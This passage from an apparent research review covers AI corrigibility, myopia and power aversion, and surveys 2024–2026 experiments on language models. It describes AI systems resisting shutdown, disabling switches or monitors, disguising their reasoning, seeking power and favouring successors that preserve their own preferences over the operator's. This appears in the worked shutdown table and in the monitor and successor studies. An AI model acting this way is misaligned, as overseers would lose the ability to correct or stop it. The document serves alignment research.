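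Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the AI would choose the same actions even if updates sent through the proper channel could never change its goal. The main theorem shows that the transformation makes any goal corrigible in this sense, provided that avoiding updates isn't itself part of the goal. Until an update arrives, the AI achieves the original goal as well as it would have without the transformation. This comparison assumes that the AI's goal doesn't itself affect how the world responds, for example by making people more willing to cooperate. Hudson also proves that if the AI's goal were sure to persist, no other corrigible goal would lead the AI to achieve the original one better.

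Hudson also proves that the AI has no incentive to tamper with its own goal, even if training has mistakenly taught it to value the reward itself. The AI receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so any change the action makes to the AI's goal comes too late to raise that reward.

To cover successors, the AI's goal needs an extra penalty for building any agent that lacks the same property, and the penalty has to be larger than anything the AI could gain by building one. Designers would need a list of the actions that build such agents. Hudson suggests starting the list with any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

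These results give the AI a reason not to resist correction, but no general reason to help. If writing a fault report took 0.1 away from the software AI's work and the original goal gave no credit for reports, the AI wouldn't write one. Hudson notes that designers can include a duty to keep people informed in the original goal. They would have to describe the duty themselves, though they could revise it later because the AI accepts updates.

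The transformed AI's behaviour also isn't short-sighted, because its predictions cover the whole future. It will gather resources for next year if doing so serves the original goal. Hudson warns that it could do great damage before anyone asked it to stop, or prevent shutdown as a side effect of something else. Hudson recommends adding incentives for caution, such as Turner and colleagues' penalty.

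### Tests of the transformation

Hudson tested the method in two grid worlds. In one, an agent has to cross two tiles to reach its goal. Each tile has a 90% chance of shutting the agent down unless the agent first presses a button that disables that tile. Only one tile is a proper shutdown channel, so the agent should leave that one active and disable the other.

Across 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs in the two versions where the proper tile was active, about as often as the 90% chance allows. Four other kinds of agent accepted it in less than 10% of runs. One of these, which had no option to reject shutdown, disabled the proper tile in 63% and 80% of runs. The free option to reject updates is meant to remove the incentive to do this.

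In the other grid world, an agent gets a reward for picking any fruit. Some unripe fruit usually triggers an update that would make the agent avoid unripe fruit. Agents with the transformed goal accepted the update in 95% to 98% of cases, depending on how much fruit there was, compared with about 5% for ordinary agents. Agents that earned a large reward for each update accepted it in 74% to 96% of cases, but they often ignored ripe fruit beside them to look for fruit that would trigger an update. Hudson's bonus avoids this because it rewards the agent for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives.

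The ICML 2026 version of *Corrigibility Transformation* adds a test on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Each model received 64 coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, and its prompt told it to cheat. The prompt also warned that a monitor would read its reasoning and that its code wouldn't run if the monitor detected cheating. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases on average. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated in 92% of cases, as instructed.

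This test is weak evidence about goals. The prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to disable it. The models could evidently follow that instruction, but it is unclear whether training could give them such a goal or whether the goal would last.

### If the myopia is only approximate

Hudson's proofs require a discount factor of exactly 0. Hudson thinks myopia is as reasonable a default to assume for a trained network as long-term goals, which may need their own training signal. But training might produce a small concern for later rewards.

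Suppose the software AI's discount factor is γ, and the engineers ask it to shut down just once. If it keeps running, it expects a reward of 10 + δ at every later step. The table shows the total value of each option, including these later rewards.

| γ | δ | Accept shutdown | Reject shutdown | Disable the switch and choose "accept" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 11 | 11.22 | 10.22 |
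| 0.1 | 3 | 13 | 11.44 | 12.44 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 13 | 13.25 | 14.25 |

At γ = 0.1, a bonus of 1 is too small, so the AI rejects shutdown. A bonus of 3 works there but fails once γ passes about 0.13. The AI then disables the switch so that shutdown requests can no longer arrive, and keeps collecting the bonus for being willing to accept them. Above about 0.14 no bonus works, because any bonus large enough to stop the AI from rejecting shutdown also makes it worth disabling the switch.

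The protection against self-modification also weakens. An AI that values the reward itself and has a discount factor of 0.1 would care as much about raising tomorrow's reward by 100 as about raising today's by 10.

The engineers may still correct the AI if they act in the right order. Suppose γ is 0.1 and δ is 1, and before asking the AI to shut down, they send an update that changes γ to 0. The AI expects its successor to accept a shutdown that the AI itself would have rejected. But if the request comes at the next step, the AI values this loss at only about 0.02 today, much less than the bonus of 1, so it accepts the update. The successor then accepts shutdown. The AI lets the engineers repair its myopia but doesn't repair it itself, and they have to know about the error because the AI has no reason to mention it.

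### Whether restraint should depend on corrigibility

Harms expects restraint to follow from corrigibility, so designers wouldn't need to add power aversion separately. In an example from *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, an AI notices that it uses more resources than it needs. It can cut its consumption to 80% without significant drawbacks, or to 45% if it becomes slow and stupid. It reasons that the principal can always let it use the resources later but can't recover them once they are gone. It also thinks she is better able to correct things with an intelligent assistant, so it doesn't immediately go below 80%. It then asks her whether this is the right balance.

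This kind of restraint can improve along with the AI's corrigibility. If the software AI avoids gaining passwords and money but overlooks influence over people, its corrigibility gives it a reason to ask whether the engineers would object to that too, whereas a separate penalty on power would not.

Harms's objection to giving an AI a second goal (which he also made in his interview with Robert Wiblin) is weaker when that goal is power aversion, because most ways of resisting correction require power. But power aversion can still stop an AI from helping engineers oversee it. Suppose an intruder has broken the system that records the software AI's actions, and the engineers ask the AI to take 2 units of access to repair it. With a penalty of 6 per unit, the AI refuses unless it values the repair at more than 12. If the designers exempt any power that the engineers grant, the penalty no longer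 gives the AI a reason to refuse, but it also doesn't discourage the AI from talking them into granting more.

Derived restraint disappears when corrigibility does. An AI that stops caring what the engineers want has no other reason to leave the company's network alone. Suppose corrigibility has a 10% chance of failing. If restraint depends on it entirely, the chance of losing both is also 10%. A separate aversion that fails 20% of the time would reduce this to 2% if the two failures were independent. They might not be, since the same flawed training could cause both. If the aversion failed in half the cases where corrigibility did, the chance of losing both would be 5%.

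Restraint derived from corrigibility also doesn't limit what the AI does on its principal's orders. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* permits the AI to acquire resources when its principal directs it to, but calls for technical limits that prevent certain harmful actions whatever the principal commands. Such limits could act as an independent safeguard without giving the AI a second goal.

Restraint may also have to come before corrigibility. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* argues that an AI can't be corrigible if it pursues aims such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, so preventing those aims is key to corrigibility. This is compatible with Harms's view if the two apply at different times. An only partly corrigible AI may need a separate restraint until its corrigibility is strong enough to restrain it.

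In the comments on Hubinger's post, Turner preferred a penalty on power to myopia, because deceiving one's trainers is a way of gaining power later. The AI would penalise itself for becoming more able to achieve its objective, though Turner wasn't sure it would pass this penalty on to its successors. Demski agreed that myopia was risky. He pointed out that an AI with a one-second horizon would use up the world's resources in half a second if that helped it in the next half. But he also compared adding penalties to locking an AI in a box, since in both cases designers have to foresee how something more intelligent than they are will get around an obstacle.

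Another participant asked how anyone could set the penalty accurately enough. According to Turner, designers need to know roughly how much useful plans are worth and at least how much more power a catastrophe would involve than a useful plan. Suppose useful plans are worth at least 10 and take 1 unit of power, a takeover takes at least 100 units, and the designers cap the value of any plan at 200. Any penalty between 2 and 10 per unit then permits the useful plans and rules out the takeover. The AI wouldn't need to correct a penalty in that range to get these results, though the calculation assumes that it counts all the power it gains, including through its helpers.

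Designers could apply Hudson's transformation to a goal that already includes such a penalty. The software AI would then avoid power because its own goal penalized power, and it would accept an update that raised the penalty from 6 to 10. If imperfect myopia later led it to reject updates, the penalty of 6 would still give it a reason not to seize the training system. But it wouldn't look for gaps in what it counted as power unless the engineers had made reporting them part of the original goal.

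## What experiments on language models show

To test these arguments directly, researchers would give a language model a small deviation of known size, let it modify itself several times, and measure the deviation after each change. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that does this for myopia or power aversion. The closest experiments each examine part of the process, such as what models say about time and power, how they rewrite their own instructions, or what kind of successor they choose.

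### How a direct test could work

Suppose the researchers want a model that cares only about its current task, and they tell every copy so. They then train one copy to give the next task a weight of 0.1 and another to give it 0.3. Each copy writes the training examples for its successor. The researchers train the successor, measure the weight it gives to the next task, and repeat this for ten rounds. If both weights fell towards 0, this would look like repair. If they stayed near 0.1 and 0.3, the copies would be preserving the deviation, and if they rose, the deviation would be growing.

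The weights could also change for reasons unrelated to the model's preferences. Its earlier training might make each successor revert towards the behaviour of an ordinary language model, which could look like repair in a test of power aversion and like growing patience in a test of myopia. To check for this, the researchers could have an unmodified model write the examples instead. They could also let half the copies ask what the researchers meant. If only those copies improved, the repair would come from deference to the researchers, as Christiano's argument implies, rather than from myopia.

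The test would have to measure what the model does as well as what it says. *SysAdmin* (2026) makes a model the administrator of a computer system, with no more access than its work requires. It counts the model as seeking power if it tries to gain resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what its tasks need. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) measures power-seeking first with multiple-choice questions that involve no task, and then with a task in which power would be useful.

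Researchers would also need a separate score for each trait. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tested two open-weight models for several tendencies, including taking opportunities to expand their own role and accepting human oversight. Further training changed some tendencies much more than others, and a single overall score would have missed the change.

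### Reconsidering plans and preferences

In 2024, Lucassen and colleagues tested for two tendencies that could together make a model abandon its alignment. The first is stepping back from a failing approach, which a good planner does when reconsidering its aims would change its next action. The second is having unstable preferences, meaning the model would change its high-level preferences if it examined them. A model with both tendencies might behave well until a difficult task made it reconsider why it was doing the task.

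To test the first tendency, the researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 solve quadratic equations by factoring, switching to the quadratic formula only if necessary. They interrupted each written solution at many points and asked whether the model should change its approach. GPT-4 became more likely to answer yes shortly before the point where it had switched, as a good planner would. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern.

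This result is fragile. Several wordings of the question seemed equally good but produced quite different answers, so the researchers picked one arbitrarily. They also meant to use only equations that can't be factored, but both transcripts in the paper show equations that can be. One is 2x² − 32x + 78 = 0, whose solutions are 3 and 13. GPT-3.5-turbo found both and still recommended trying another approach. Some of the switching may therefore have been poor arithmetic rather than planning.

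To test the second tendency, the researchers used cards from the game Dominion. They asked each model which of two cards it would rather have, for every pair in a random set of six, and looked for circular preferences like those of Omohundro's traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago. GPT-4 had far fewer of these than GPT-3.5-turbo. When shown a circular preference and asked whether to keep it, GPT-4 chose to remove it every time, under all six wordings of the question. GPT-3.5-turbo didn't always choose to remove it.

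Lucassen et al. conclude that both tendencies increased with scale and capability. For preferences, this is true only in the sense that GPT-4 was more ready to change its inconsistent ones. Its preferences were more consistent to begin with. Two models are also too few to establish a trend. In a third test, four models had to find the best of three levers with random payouts. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but there was no clear order among the three versions of GPT-4.

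Because removing a circular preference corrects a lapse, the experiment doesn't show what GPT-4 would do with a consistent preference that its designers never intended, such as a discount factor of 0.1. It also ended with GPT-4's answer, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 would choose cards differently afterwards or what would happen over several rounds of changes.

### Attitudes to time

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked many models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The functions fitted the choices of larger models better. To measure time discounting, they had each model choose between $1,000 immediately and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. If a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year, it values a dollar in a year at half a dollar now. Repeating this calculation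 for each delay gives a discount curve.

A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely and an exponential one fitted them poorly. Across the other models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit got worse. The main analysis left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve. The paper infers that larger models place considerable weight on the distant future, but that weight also depends on how steep the curve is.

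If GPT-4o really discounted this way at every moment and foresaw its own changes of mind, it would have a reason to make its successor more patient. But the experiment measured every delay from the same starting date, so it doesn't establish that GPT-4o discounts this way at every moment. A model could give hyperbolic weights to fixed dates and keep those weights as the dates approached. Its preferences would then be time-consistent, and it wouldn't have this reason to change its successor. To find out, researchers would have to tell the model that a year had passed and offer the same payments again. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) gives language models the choices between $100 and $110 that revealed preference reversals in people, but these don't settle the question either, because the model makes them all on the same day.

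The curve could have other causes. A model's answers might reflect the risk that distant payments never arrive, or repeat what people usually say about money. And a model's preferences about dollars may be a poor guide to how it weighs its own later tasks.

Later measurements make it less clear that models have a stable discount rate. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire that scores impatience as a number, k. They found values below 0.005 for language models and about 0.013 for people. Under the questionnaire's hyperbolic formula, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today to the people and at least $87 to the models. But reasoning before answering made a small model more impatient and a somewhat larger one more patient. The paper leaves open whether a hyperbolic curve fits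 language models.

The same researchers gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the money had to arrive within one to five years, only the first option met the deadline. The small model they studied most closely chose the later payment anyway about half the time, mainly because of the order in which the options appeared. Only the more advanced commercial models, such as GPT-5.4 and several Claude models, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that, for most models, the chance of waiting for a later payment didn't vary with the size of the payment and the delay as ordinary discounting would predict.

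A model that ignores its deadline may seem patient without caring about the future, so researchers running a direct test would first have to check that it understands the choice. They might also be able to create the deviation artificially. Rios-Sialer and colleagues made the small model favour long-term or short-term answers by adding a signal to its internal activity. The best setting multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, though stronger signals made the model's writing worse. Rios-Sialer and colleagues didn't test whether a model altered this way would pass the shift on to a successor.

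### Attitudes to power and to value change

Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much personal power each outcome would give an AI, and compared these scores with how much each model valued the outcomes. Larger models tended strongly to disfavour outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, meaning power that relies on physical force, although a few capable models still favoured them. Models of all sizes moderately favoured non-coercive power.

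This resembles the case of the AI whose rule covered passwords and money but not influence over people. A model that dislikes only force may gain a great deal of power by persuasion without violating its own standard. But the comparison can't show that models want such power for its own sake. If an AI runs a hospital well, it has power and also cures patients, and a model might value that outcome only for the cures.

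They also tested how models regard changes to their own values. If a model preferred outcome A to outcome B, they asked it to rate a future in which it preferred B to A. Larger models disliked such reversals more, relative to other outcomes, when the original preference was strong. The paper calls this a decline in corrigibility, and it fits Omohundro's prediction that an agent will want to protect its goals.

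However, the reversals came from randomly chosen pairs of outcomes, not from corrections requested by an overseer. Tom, the shop assistant who believes in honest advice, would be appalled at the thought of coming to prefer dishonesty, but he would still let the owner correct him. A corrigible model could give the same answers as Tom. The paper acknowledges that its results don't show models actively resisting changes to their values. The models also couldn't choose how to change themselves, so the results don't show what would happen to a small deviation over time.

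### Whether stated preferences affect conduct

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, give a reason to doubt that preferences found in this way guide what a model does. They fitted utility functions to seven models' choices about matters such as saving lives in different countries. The functions correctly predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. Each model then did writing tasks, such as essays and translations, after reading that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition.

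If the models cared about these outcomes, they should have worked harder for the ones they ranked highly. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred work done after a direct appeal for effort in 76.8% of comparisons, so the models were able to do better. The models also did somewhat worse work when success would fund something plainly harmful, so the stakes can affect their conduct.

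The result means that a hyperbolic discount curve or a dislike of coercive power, measured through hypothetical choices, is weak evidence about what a model would do. It doesn't show that models ignore their preferences when they design a successor, because each task was a single piece of writing and none involved waiting or gaining power.

A single utility function may also be the wrong description. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to estimate how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. No single function could reproduce the answers. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, but a model asked to serve an overseer has to do the same. If its judgements conflict, its view of what the overseer wants may depend on how it frames the question.

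### Rewriting instructions over many rounds

Stroganov's experiments come closer to a direct test because they cover many rounds. Six models began with an empty system prompt, which normally holds the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. In each round, a model drafted new instructions, tested them in conversations with a copy of itself, and either adopted them or stopped. Most runs had a limit of 20 rounds, but Stroganov let one run of GPT-4o continue to 101.

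For each model, honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs, usually from the first round. When models had no assigned goal, none of the 134 prompts they wrote contained words for domination or power-seeking. However, 22 of the 54 runs dropped a mention of honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty from an earlier version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one prompt to eight words that didn't mention helpfulness. Stroganov measured values only in the text of the prompts, and the model's training stayed the same, so this omission doesn't show that the model became less helpful.

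The models in these runs also judged their own changes poorly. Stroganov had each model compare answers written under its old and new prompts, without telling it which was which. GPT-4o couldn't reliably distinguish the old answers from the new for any of the 20 changes sampled from its runs. GPT-5.1 preferred the old answer in 8 of 18 comparisons, often because the new one was longer and less concrete, and preferred the new answer in 3. In 631 notes and explanations, no model mentioned that an apparent improvement might be due to chance.

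In Tětek and colleagues' model, an agent that makes small errors when choosing a successor can deteriorate badly, but only if the errors tend in the same direction. GPT-5.1's errors did, since its prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400. The sample is small, though, and worse answers do not necessarily mean that its goals changed.

No model in these experiments started with a known deviation. The five models that Stroganov could still test ended with values closer to their own original ones than to those of any other model. This suggests that earlier training continues to draw a model toward its original values, so a deviation that researchers put only in the prompt might disappear even if the model had no disposition to correct it.

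Conversely, a change could survive after engineers remove the instruction that caused it. In a pilot for *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers edited an agent's prompt, let the agent accumulate memories, then restored the prompt and measured how far its answers still differed from the originals. They never restored the prompt and cleared the memory together, so they couldn't tell whether the edit had left a lasting effect or whether any extra memories would have changed the answers.

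### Choosing a successor

Whether a model passes on a disposition may depend on what it regards as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open-weight models to identify with different things, such as their running process, model family, goal or preferences. The training examples described what "I" meant and when it would cease to exist, but expressed no wishes.

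In one scenario, a model about to be retired decided how to train a more capable successor. In 96% of cases, the original models chose a successor that would follow the human operator. The versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so in 41% to 46% of cases, and about as often chose to make the successor a continuation of themselves. In another scenario, each version could change the mix of examples that would teach the successor what it was. Depending on the version, it gave half the mix to its own view in 67% to 88% of cases.

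In a third scenario, models had to choose whether their successor should inherit their preferences or have different ones, with no option to defer to the operator. Even the original models, which had almost always deferred when they could, chose inheritance about 98% of the time. A test with only these two choices could therefore make a model that would readily accept correction look determined to preserve its preferences.

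All the choices were hypothetical, and no scenario went beyond a single successor. Hao and Ho didn't train the successors the models chose, so the results don't show whether a disposition would weaken or strengthen from one model to the next. They also didn't make any model deviate from myopia or power aversion.

The results may still matter for a power-averse AI with a penalty on its own power, because that penalty covers a successor only if the AI counts the successor as itself. Training an AI to identify with its preferences might give it a reason not to build a power-hungry successor. But in Hao and Ho's experiments, the same training made models 24 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to replace their preferences. The AI might therefore also become more attached to a mistaken idea of what counts as power.
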